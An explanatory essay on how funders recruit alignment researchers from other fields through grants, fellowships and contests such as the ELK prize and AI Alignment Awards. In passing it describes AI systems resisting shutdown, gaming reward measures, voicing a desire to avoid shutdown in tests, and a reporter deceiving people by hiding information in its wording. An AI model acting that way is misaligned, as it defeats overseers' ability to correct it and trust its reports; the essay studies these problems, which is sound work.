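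Existing work relabelled as alignment research may still be useful. If a theorem from economics solves an alignment problem, the funder gains whether or not the economist changed direction to prove it. Most of the winners in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study of InnoCentive reused something that already existed. But a grant for work that would have gone ahead anyway adds little, except perhaps a clearer account of why the work matters to alignment.

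Myers's comparison of winners and losers is the best reply to the charge that applicants only relabel their existing work. The winners' later papers were closer to the NIH's topic than those of equally good losers, which should not have happened if the winners had only changed the wording of their applications. Relabelling is also harder when a funder asks narrow questions than when it sets a broad theme. A funder could compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, much as Myers did, and ask about proposals that hardly differ from them.

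The objection about reviewers is harder to answer. Committees tend to trust strong credentials and plans that resemble earlier successes, which puts someone proposing to enter a new field at a disadvantage. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) cite work by Packalen and Bhattacharya, who estimated the age of the main idea in each of a large set of biomedical papers. They found that since the 2000s the NIH has been most likely to support papers built on ideas of middling age and less likely to support those built on the newest ideas, a pattern that did not hold in the 1990s.

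Changing the review rules may not be enough to spread grants beyond the most prestigious universities. Fast Grants did not formally consider an applicant's institution, and its founders had hoped to find good work outside those universities, but a large share of the money still went to people at the top twenty universities. The founders say many of these recipients had little or no other funding when they applied, so the reviewers may have been choosing strong projects that needed money.

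Some caution about newcomers may also be justified. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that admitted students who had changed subject graduated at a rate about 11% lower than others, and found no reliable evidence that they made up for it with unusually influential papers. They had met a higher standard for admission, so one might have expected them to do better.

But a preference for credentials need not exclude people from other fields. Eva Silverstein had a long record in theoretical physics when the Alignment Project funded her, and a panel can recognise a record like that even when the work has nothing to do with AI. The bias is a much greater obstacle for a newcomer with the same idea and no publications, who would probably have a better chance in a contest that hides entrants' names.

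## The case for mentored fellowships and residencies

An early version of the case for fellowships came from people who had run or entered a contest. In early 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* named the winners of the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, which had drawn ten entries. Readers discussed why interest had faded. One participant guessed that about 30 people had tried the first round and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. Another suspected that beginners did not want to compete with professionals who already had funding. One winner had developed an entry in time left over from coursework and research on molecules, but several readers felt the money mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. An organiser concluded that beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and that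 a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

Mentoring is meant to give newcomers things they can't easily buy, such as research taste. MATS describes this as the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. After interviewing employers, MATS called it perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill. A mathematician who reads alone may spend six months on a question that alignment researchers abandoned years ago, when any of them could have explained why in one conversation.

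Newcomers who work alone also struggle to get feedback, according to *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which the London company Conjecture published to explain its own training programme. Feedback in alignment comes mainly from other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any. Without it they find it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their work bears on the main problem. Jonathan Ward, who went through two early OpenAI programmes before joining its alignment team, told OpenAI that a mentor, the company's tools and its community helped Ward "acquire a research taste". OpenAI was advertising a programme when it quoted Ward, so it had a reason to choose a satisfied participant.

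Survey results are more modest. In the winter 2023–24 cohort at MATS, 38% of participants considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. On average, they thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of 10, less than their breadth of knowledge (1.93 points). Taste may take longer than a few months to develop. If so, a short fellowship can only begin to teach the skill its supporters value most.

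Some funders think money and encouragement can be enough. In a comment on *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal to support about three people for two years with no conditions, a small funder described seeking out a mathematics PhD and paying about $12,000 for a year of study. The mathematician later found "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a language model behave strangely. In the funder's experience, knowing that someone believes in them motivates people far more than worrying about money does. But this is one success that the funder chose to mention, and the funder finds such people by spending time in the right circles, which would miss an economist whom nobody in alignment has met.

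### From application to job

MATS has analysed its own admissions in unusual detail, so its programme is the best place to see where people from other fields drop out. Many probably never apply. MATS (2026) says a background in machine learning is helpful but not required, yet its ideal applicant knows AI safety about as well as someone who has finished an introductory course in it, and few philosophers or biologists take such a course without a specific reason to.

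The first screening removes few people. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 passed it. A language model then graded their materials, and only 804 reached the mentors. On the track for experimental work, by far the largest, MATS calculated

score = 0.50 × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

*T* = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

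Here *R* is research skill, *T* technical skill and *S* soft skills. MATS multiplied *R* by 1 if the applicant's research experience matched the chosen projects directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose a physicist scores 9 out of 10 for research, 10 for mathematics, 5 for software, 3 for machine-learning engineering and 7 for soft skills. The total would be 7.3 if the research were directly relevant, but 5.5 if MATS classed it as distant. A machine-learning student with 6 for research, 6 for mathematics, 7 for software, 8 for machine-learning engineering and 7 for soft skills would get 6.6. The formula predicted mentors' choices fairly well overall, but MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* suggests that the formula gave machine-learning engineering more weight than those choices justified.

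Work tests are another hurdle. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS gives a coding test of three to five hours to applicants for experimental work, but not to those on its other tracks. A theorist who programs slowly may fail the test for a reason that has little to do with research ability. In a review of several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that coding scores predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Mentors could rate only those who got in, so this doesn't show that someone who can't program would cope. Information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort, so a good researcher could easily look unpromising on paper.

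The mentors then rejected the largest share. They ranked 189 of the 804 applicants as people they would like to work with, and MATS made 126 offers. Newcomers are at a disadvantage at this stage because they are unknown. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 9.7% of those with an academic referee from science or engineering outside AI and 10.3% of those with one from the social sciences or humanities. Part of this gap must reflect experience, since people who know referees at AI safety organisations have often already worked in the field.

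The choice of mentor also matters. Mentors who study the internal workings of models gave a lot of weight to mathematics, while those who work on controlling and overseeing AI preferred software engineers. Applicants rank mentors too. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted places, 40 joined their first-choice group and 66 joined one of their top three.

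Fellows spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor and writing a research plan. A research manager helps when the work stalls, and fellows present a poster at the end. Newcomers can easily lose much of the fellowship to learning the basics. In 2022 PIBBSS, as Principles of Intelligence was then called, ran a six-week reading group beforehand so that fellows would arrive knowing the main arguments about AI risk. It still found that fellows were drawn back to their home disciplines. Some had other commitments, and academics tended to wait until they had a proper paper, when a quick post would have let alignment researchers criticise the idea sooner.

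Extension funding lets fellows continue after the first few months. At MATS, over 80% of fellows receive another six to twelve months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review. A professor on summer leave, or a doctoral student with a thesis to finish, may have to decline the extension even if the work has gone well.

Even those who stay may not find a job quickly. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision. Participants in the winter 2023–24 programme told MATS their biggest remaining obstacles were funding and their publication record. Even a long list of papers on cell signalling probably won't help a biologist impress an alignment team.

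### Three designs

Many fellowships teach newcomers the mentor's agenda. At Anthropic, mentors pitch experimental projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows aim to publish a paper. In one project, fellows showed that one model's preference for owls could transfer to another model through lists of numbers. Fellows who work this way get informed feedback from the start, and employers can easily judge the result. But a physicist on such a project mostly contributes general mathematical and experimental skills, and may never use any physics.

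Other fellowships ask newcomers to use the tools of their own discipline. When PIBBSS began, alignment researchers proposed analogies between AI and biological or social systems, and experts on those systems spent twelve weeks exploring the analogies. The 2022 cohort paired 20 fellows, including philosophers, neuroscientists and economists, with 14 mentors. The organisers judged that roughly half of the projects on the theory of agency, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. Researchers in other disciplines already ask similar questions about these topics in similar terms.

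Projects that applied ideas such as evolutionary theory to how current models learn had more trouble, because fellows and mentors had to invent a common vocabulary. The successful ones tended to come from fellows who already knew some machine learning. For its 2026–27 winter fellowship, PIBBSS has applicants develop a proposal and find a mentor over several interviews, and does not expect them to arrive with a project.

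Residencies put newcomers to work on a laboratory's current projects. OpenAI's residency, which replaced programmes that relied more on a curriculum, places residents directly in its research teams. By contrast, the company's Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, provides a mentor, a cohort and computing credits but no access to internal systems. Residents have less say over their subject, since the laboratory decides what its teams work on. Lazarus reports that OpenAI requires no degree of residents but expects the same level of mathematics and programming as from permanent staff. Many physicists could meet that standard, but probably few philosophers.

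### The shortage of mentors

All three designs depend on a small number of experienced researchers. A commenter in the 2019 discussion called their time the scarcest resource in the field and doubted that paying them would help, because mentoring takes time from their own research. Employers told MATS much the same in late 2025. Even if an organisation has money, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its summer 2026 applicants.

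Mentors seem less worried about the lost time. Eight of the ten who answered a PIBBSS survey in 2022 thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six thought it was better. Several had gained new perspectives on their own research. But four of the 14 mentors did not answer, and people who volunteer to mentor presumably expect to enjoy it.

The benefit to mentors may also shrink. Employers in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it. A mentor who can give experiments to an AI agent has less use for an assistant, though one with expertise in another subject may still be useful.

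Willing mentors may not be scarce. For its winter 2025 cohort, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors, who asked for a total of 223 fellows. The cohort had about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. MATS had just set up an independent board to choose mentors, so the limit may have been the number of people the board trusted, or it may have been funding and office space. A funder can pay for office space, but it takes years to develop a mentor whom such a board would approve.

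Programmes can also make mentors' time go further. At MATS, the median participant in winter 2023–24 reported getting 10% more done because of the research managers. Principles of Intelligence let a few fellows work without a mentor after checking that they had a promising idea and could work independently, and it thought this went well. AFFINE's first alignment seminar, in 2026, had some mentors but relied mainly on participants teaching one another.

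People in the 2019 discussion suggested borrowing mentors from other fields to teach general research skills. That would help undergraduates more than the researchers this funding is meant to attract. A physicist with a doctorate already knows how to do research but lacks knowledge specific to alignment, which neither a mentor from physics nor a fellow newcomer can provide.

### Selecting for agreement

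Mentors may choose fellows who already think like them, and then train those fellows to think even more like them. If a funder recruits an economist for an outside perspective, the mentorship could remove that perspective.

MATS has some evidence on selection from a question that asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks. It scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. Most of the gap arose before the mentors saw the applications. A poor match may come from ignorance more often than from originality, but a newcomer with an unusual but well-founded view of the risks would still score badly. MATS calls the question an effective screen, but it is effective only at predicting mentors' choices, so it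 can't identify good researchers whom the mentors would overlook.

A comment under *Alignment Fellowship* raises a similar worry about using prediction markets to fund whatever a few admired experts would approve. If those experts have blind spots, the market would penalise anyone who tried to explore them.

In 2022 Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month paid programme for people who wanted to develop their own research agendas. Conjecture had complained that existing programmes worked like apprenticeships, and Refine did not match each participant with a mentor. Its organiser hoped for agendas radically different from the established ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different. One was still working out an idea, one had found an opportunity to help build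 the field, and one wanted more training first.

Five people are too few to settle the question, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Still, removing the apprenticeship did not produce the originality the organiser wanted. The organiser partly blamed the advertising. Refine had recruited through effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, where many people already interested in alignment meet, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. If that is right, much of the conformity comes from where programmes look for applicants, and advertising in linguistics departments would be an easier remedy than doing without mentors.

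Some conformity may be useful at first, if only to stop an economist from repeating what others have already tried. Fellowships that ask newcomers to bring their own tools should preserve more of the outside perspective, because the fellow knows things the mentor doesn't. But these fellowships also have a reason to choose people who need less help applying their expertise to AI. After difficulties in 2022, PIBBSS planned to give more weight to machine learning experience when choosing fellows for projects on current AI systems. Those fellows would probably make faster progress, but they would also be more like the field's existing researchers.

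## Whether contests found new people and lasting ideas

Three contests paid about $400,000 for alignment ideas between 2018 and 2023. The last winners received their money more than three years ago, so the two-year test for lasting researchers applies to all of them. A few winners came from other fields and stayed. Most of the lasting ideas came from people already working on alignment. The main exception is a philosopher's proposal for AI systems that have no reason to resist shutdown.

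### What the organisers asked for and what they paid

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018, with money from Paul Christiano. It had no set question. Mowshowitz and Slepnev invited technical, philosophical and strategic ideas, and a public blog post was enough to enter. They commented on early entries to help people improve them. The first round drew over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000.

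In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran and judged a contest on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published, and $50,000 for a method that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

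The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–2023 invited entries on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off. About ten undergraduate and graduate students were to screen the entries, and four alignment researchers, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, judged the best ones. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. They received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes, the largest being $16,000.

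| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Awards | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | $15,000 | 6 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $1,390 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | about $66,000 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | $560 |

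(A history of the AI Alignment Prize on the forum LessWrong gives its total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

In the AI Alignment Prize, the average reward per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. Entrants didn't know how many rivals they had until the results came out, so they couldn't respond to the better odds of a smaller field, which one reader argued should stabilise the numbers. They also couldn't have planned on an average of $2,000 in the last round, because the organisers had promised only $10,000 in total and then paid twice that. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round and limited each person to one entry in the fourth, whereas some people had earlier submitted three or four pieces at once.

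The ELK prize paid much better than the early rounds. If an entry took 20 to 30 hours, as Karnofsky estimated, the average proposal earned about $46 to $70 an hour. That is good money for a student. An engineer whose time is worth $75 an hour would have earned, on average, between $110 and $860 less than the time was worth, a gap small enough that interest in the problem could easily make up for it. However, about 70% of the proposals earned nothing.

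### The vault puzzle and its winning answers

ARC's example of an AI guarding a diamond has two parts, a predictor and a reporter. The predictor computes what will happen if the vault's traps and doors move in a certain way, including what the cameras will show. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

ARC calls the truthful reporter the direct translator, because it translates what the predictor has computed into plain language. The alternative, the human simulator, calculates what a person watching the cameras would believe.

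Training looks for the reporter with the lowest score on something like

score = errors on questions people can answer + penalty

Both reporters make the same errors, so an entrant had to find a penalty that would always be lower for the direct translator.

Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing a penalty on abrupt changes in answers. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond in place. Raising the screen takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. Little has changed in the vault between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator's answers barely change. But the human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond, because the video no longer shows the screen going up, and the rule should penalize that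 switch.

ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them barely changes the predictor's internal state but greatly changes what that state represents. With such a predictor, the honest reporter's answers would change sharply, while the dishonest reporter's might not.

Several winners, including Jacob Hilton, proposed penalising a reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true.

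The most popular approach was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's calculations. True answers ought to be more useful for this than a simulation of human beliefs. But the reporter could encode information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The second AI would learn the code and do well, while people would still get false answers about the diamond. Some entrants limited the reporter to short answers and required them to be consistent with each other. ARC awarded prizes for these versions because breaking them took a further pessimistic assumption.

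More than half of the winning entries in *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), belong to one family of approaches, which was more overlap than ARC had expected. Some entries contained new tricks and counterexamples, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC found a counterexample to each main family, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The contest was therefore an expensive way to buy new ideas. But ARC had said in advance that it would also reward ideas it already knew, because a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. So the prize worked partly like a small grant for studying ELK, but one paid only to people who had studied it successfully.

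### Who the winners were

The 17 awards in the AI Alignment Prize went to 14 people. Most already worked at institutions known for research on AI risk. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each won in three of the four rounds. Awards won or shared by either of them accounted for $28,000 of the $60,000 awarded. The three winners whom the organisers described as unaffiliated received $5,000 between them.

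Alexander Turner is the best example of a newcomer. He was a student researching computational molecule design when he won $2,500 in the third round. He told Mowshowitz and Slepnev's readers that he had thought about his main idea for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. The idea began as part of an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and later became his final project in a statistics course. He wrote a second winning post in about 13 hours. CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern when he won $7,500 in the last round. He later worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, so he easily passes the two-year test.

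ELK drew a wider mix of people. Marks was a doctoral student in pure mathematics when he won. He finished his Harvard doctorate in 2023, on a branch of number theory called p-adic Hodge theory, then took a postdoctoral post studying the internal workings of language models. He now leads a team at Anthropic. Funders of mathematicians hope for recruits like him, but few people have moved as far between fields.

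Adam Jermyn, who shared an ELK prize with Nicholas Schiefer, was an astrophysicist. He too went to Anthropic, where he joined the team that studies models' internal workings.

Hilton has stayed in alignment research, but the contest did not bring him into it. His background looks similar to Marks's, with a doctorate in set theory according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, but he had already moved to OpenAI, where he worked on training models from human feedback. In January 2022, while the contest was still open, he published an essay on truthful language models as preparation for aligning more capable AI.

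Many other ELK winners were also insiders. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who entered together, were safety researchers at DeepMind. Abram Demski had already won the AI Alignment Prize with Garrabrant, and John Maxwell had won a first-round prize in 2018. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 in the first round of judging, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. ARC did not hide entrants' names, although there is no sign that it favoured people it knew.

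Scott Viteri, a doctoral student in computer science, won $10,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He kept working on questions close to ELK, including how to make a model's written reasoning contain the information that its answer depends on. ARC also gave $11,000 in retroactive prizes for four proposals made before the contest. One recipient thought they would have been only half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Viteri, and suggested giving him a quarter of the money.

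The quarter comes from the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit. It averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri comes first, his comment alone produces no proposal, so he adds nothing. If he comes second, he raises the chance of the proposal from one half to one. His share is

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼

Few contests reward people whose comments help someone else win. An entrant competing for a fixed sum may have a reason to keep a good comment private until the deadline.

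### Whether ARC hired an entrant

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire, so its hiring record is a fair test. In 2026 it lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Only Hilton is among the named ELK winners. Beth Barnes, who won a prize with Nate Thomas, also worked at ARC and built the evaluations team that later became METR. Both she and Hilton had already worked at OpenAI.

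The Alignment Research Center (ARC) employed at least two entrants, but neither needed a contest to show that they could do alignment research. ARC may also have hired entrants who didn't win, but it did not publish their names, so the public record can't rule this out. It also ran an ordinary hiring round in early 2022. When it later wanted more researchers with a theoretical background, it advertised another hiring round instead of holding a second contest. Based on the public record, the contest seems to have helped other employers, particularly Anthropic, more than it helped ARC.

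### The winners of the Alignment Awards

The largest prize in the AI Alignment Awards, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford who had worked on population ethics. He has since worked mainly on making AI agents that do not resist shutdown, and so he is also a lasting researcher. (He held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023 too.)

There is too little public evidence about the other four winners' later work to count any of them as having stayed in alignment research. Paul de Font-Reaulx, who won $5,000, was a philosopher, and Elliot Nelson, who won $6,000, had trained in physics. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof, and Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 for a way to simplify an AI's calculations into explanations that people could check.

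Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 and had already won an ELK prize. Wentworth wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed a strong understanding of one part of the problem that people often miss. De Font-Reaulx argued that people can predict each other's preferences because values form a hierarchy. For example, someone wants a train ticket because they want to visit a friend. An AI that learned the hierarchy could work out preferences nobody had told it about. Wentworth found the idea novel but thought the paper developed it very little. In both cases the judges seem to have paid for promising thinkers as much as for their proposals.

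The remaining prize, $6,000, went to three people at Anthropic who had worked with Ethan Perez. They had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. On these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinion and to express a desire to avoid shutdown. Researchers still use the tests, so the idea has lasted, but the winners were not new to the field and their work did not respond to the contest's question as Thornley's did.

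Two recipients of honourable mentions later did well-known work. Jan Betley was the lead author of 2025 research that found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Leon Lang, who had a background in mathematics, studied how training can go wrong when the people rating an AI see only part of what it did. Neither result grew out of a winning proposal, and the judges could hardly have predicted them. The contest still picked out both people, though for only $1,000 each, which suggests that the ranking among the top dozen entries was not a very good guide to who would do important work later.

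Across the three contests, Turner, Marks, Jermyn and Thornley are the clearest cases of people who came from other work, won, and stayed, though there may well be others among the less prominent ELK winners. Dividing $400,000 by four gives about $100,000 each, before counting the judges' time. This figure doesn't account for whether the four would have come anyway, or for the value of the ideas and of entrants who didn't win.

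### Thornley's answer to the shutdown problem

An AI with a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't do much for its goal once it is off. Rewarding it for shutting down might give it a reason to press its own shutdown button. Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

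Thornley first proved two theorems about when this is difficult. Roughly, they imply that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to influence the button one way or the other. His theorems needed weaker assumptions than earlier ones, which covered agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that escapes the problem must violate at least one of his assumptions. He considered each and chose to give up Completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

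Suppose a delivery robot is indifferent between shutting down at noon and shutting down at five o'clock, with ten deliveries made in either case. An eleventh delivery before five would make it prefer the later shutdown and give it a reason to block the shutdown button at noon. Thornley instead wanted a robot with a preferential gap, meaning that it has no preference between the two times and an extra delivery in either case does not create one. The robot would still prefer eleven deliveries to ten if the shutdown time were the same.

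Real choices involve uncertainty, so Thornley added rules for gambles. Roughly, the agent should not accept worse results at each possible shutdown time just to make a later shutdown more likely. It then works hard for however long it has, but will not sacrifice anything to get more time.

His entry also proposed a way to train such an agent: put it in the same situation many times and reward it for balancing its choices between shorter and longer runs. In 2024, Thornley and four co-authors tested this with simple agents that collected coins in small grids. An agent could press a button that delayed its shutdown. In simplified form, the reward was

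reward = (coins collected ÷ most coins available in a run of that length) × *λ*ⁿ

where *n* is how often the agent has already chosen a run of that length, and *λ* is a number below one. If *λ* is 0.9, an agent that chooses the long run for the third time receives only 81% of the usual reward. It does best by collecting as many coins as it can in every run while varying the length. The trained agents learned both habits.

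This is encouraging, but an agent in a small grid has no understanding of shutdown and no way to deceive its trainers. Thornley warned in the entry that training might not produce preferences general enough to hold in new situations, and that an agent might lose them as it became more capable. Soares called the entry a great start and wanted much more on what else goes wrong when an agent violates the usual axioms of rational choice.

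Thornley and his collaborators have continued to develop the proposal. If co-authors count as people other than the author, the proposal is the clearest case of a researcher from another field bringing a lasting idea to an alignment contest.

### Snyder's impossibility result

Snyder's entry was much shorter and offered only an impossibility result. It stated two conditions that an agent indifferent to shutdown should meet and showed that no consistent agent can meet both.

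- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action gives higher expected utility whether or not shutdown happens, the agent prefers it, however it affects the chance of shutdown.

The proof uses a choice between four actions. The numbers below are an illustration of how such a choice can work.

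| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B make shutdown equally likely, so the first condition requires the agent to prefer A, which has the higher expected utility. B is better than C in both columns, so the second condition requires the agent to prefer B to C. The first condition also requires it to prefer C to D, and the second requires it to prefer D to A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever action it takes, it would prefer another.

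Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem can now ask which condition it fails to meet. Thornley's agent appears to fail the first. It need not prefer A to B, because A is better in one case and worse in the other. As a result, it will sometimes turn down a bet that looks obviously good to someone who knows how likely shutdown is.

Soares expected the result to be a useful tool for analysing other proposals. It is easy to apply, but there is little sign that later researchers have built on it, so it does not clearly count as a lasting idea.

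### Ideas from the first contest

The AI Alignment Prize produced several lasting ideas, mostly from people who already had jobs in the field. Garrabrant's first winning post sorted the ways in which a measure can stop tracking what it is supposed to measure:

- People who select for a high score also select for luck.
- The link between score and goal can break down at extreme values.
- Raising the score directly may do nothing for the goal.
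- Other agents may learn to game the score.

Within months, a reader and Garrabrant turned the post into a more formal paper. Alignment researchers still use these categories when they discuss models that exploit flaws in their reward.

Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for a research agenda to develop mathematical guarantees about how learning agents behave. Other mathematicians have since joined her work on it. Tobias Baumann suggested in his first-round entry giving an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it would also care about, so that anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would target that goal instead. Game theorists later developed this into a more general theory of how people can safely instruct the agents that bargain for them.

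Turner's winning idea in the last round was to penalise an AI for side effects without listing them. The agent receives

reward − *λ* × (average change in its ability to achieve other goals)

where the change is measured against doing nothing. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that needs an intact vase, and one that seizes a power station can suddenly do a great many things. Both lose points. Turner and his colleagues extended the method to more complex simulated environments, but he then moved on to other subjects. He lasted in the field longer than the idea that won him the prize lasted in his own research.

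The organisers declined to publish a list of all the entries because they wanted to draw attention only to the winners. Many entrants had posted their work publicly, but without a full list nobody can systematically compare what happened to the winning and losing ideas.

### What became of ELK

ELK lasted much better than the winning entries. The next major step by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a paper on the presumption of independence, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption means treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. An engineer might multiply the failure rates of two alarms to estimate how often both will fail, then raise the estimate after learning that they share a power supply. ARC wanted to make this kind of reasoning precise enough to explain what a neural network does.

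An explanation like that could help detect a problem in the vault. If it accounts for the reassuring picture the predictor forecasts on ordinary days but not for the picture it forecasts today, someone may have tampered with the camera. This approach does not resemble any of the main families of contest entries.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 to pursue the same general programme. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC may find out within a year. ARC is still working on the question it asked in 2022, but the contest seems to have contributed little to its current answer.

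Researchers elsewhere have studied more practical versions of the question. In 2023, the nonprofit Redwood Research built a benchmark around tampered measurements, a setup that closely resembles the vault. In 2025, a group that included Marks trained language models to keep a secret and then tested various ways to extract it. Marks had also studied how models internally represent true and false statements. His contest entry about sudden changes in a reporter's answers has had little visible influence, but he spent years on the underlying problem.

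The shutdown problem also existed long before the contest that rewarded Thornley, having come from a 2015 paper whose lead author, Soares, was later one of the judges. ARC had likewise published its report on ELK before it offered any prizes. Good problem statements take experienced researchers a long time to write, and both contests relied on existing ones. The prizes then gave newcomers a reason to read them carefully. Publishing the same questions without prizes would keep many of the benefits, but would probably attract fewer readers.

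### People who took part without winning

An ELK entrant who had just moved to Berkeley later reviewed the contest's effect on people there. The contest was one of the entrant's first encounters with AI safety. People discussed training methods over lunch and dinner in January and February 2022, and some held weekend retreats on the problem. For many junior researchers, the contest was their first chance to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work.

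The reviewer persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley so they could work on ELK together. The friend stayed, learned technical AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer did not claim that this wouldn't have happened without the contest, but thought the contest had probably sped it up considerably, an effect that a list of winners would not show.

The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. If so, ARC paid between $550 and $2,700 per person. A fellowship costs more per person, but three months with a mentor is worth much more than a few evenings spent reading a report.

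The reviewer also had criticisms. The report was long and dense, and ARC had not explained clearly how a solution would fit into a larger plan for safe AI. People kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem or only part of it. The reviewer was unconvinced by the rule that a single counterexample defeats a proposal, and would have preferred to ask how much each method reduced the risk. The reviewer also had some sympathy for the view that ELK had made people's thinking less independent. A contest that asks everyone the same question can narrow a field, much as a mentor with a fixed agenda can.

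The AI Alignment Prize also reached people who had not planned to take part. One reader of the first results wrote that the prize had led them to put some effort into alignment, though not because of the money. They guessed that the prize had shown them that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. Another reader had not realised that a blog post could win. These are only website comments, but they fit the evidence from Victorian farm machinery, where recognition seemed to attract inventors more than cash did.

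### The dispute over the judges

The value of recognition depends on who gives it, and one machine-learning researcher saw this as a problem for the AI Alignment Awards. The four main judges had, by the researcher's count, one first-author paper between them at leading machine-learning conferences. The researcher did not doubt that they could judge the entries well, but worried outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and still could not persuade a single senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

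Sam Bowman, an academic helping with another AI safety contest, agreed. He thought large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look suspicious to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. The contest he was helping with had similar problems but reduced them with more measurable criteria and a larger, more varied panel.

The organisers asked for suggestions for more judges and defended their plans, apparently citing feedback from machine-learning researchers. The original critic was not persuaded, and expected more than 60% of the people in their own lab to react badly if they looked at the judging panel.

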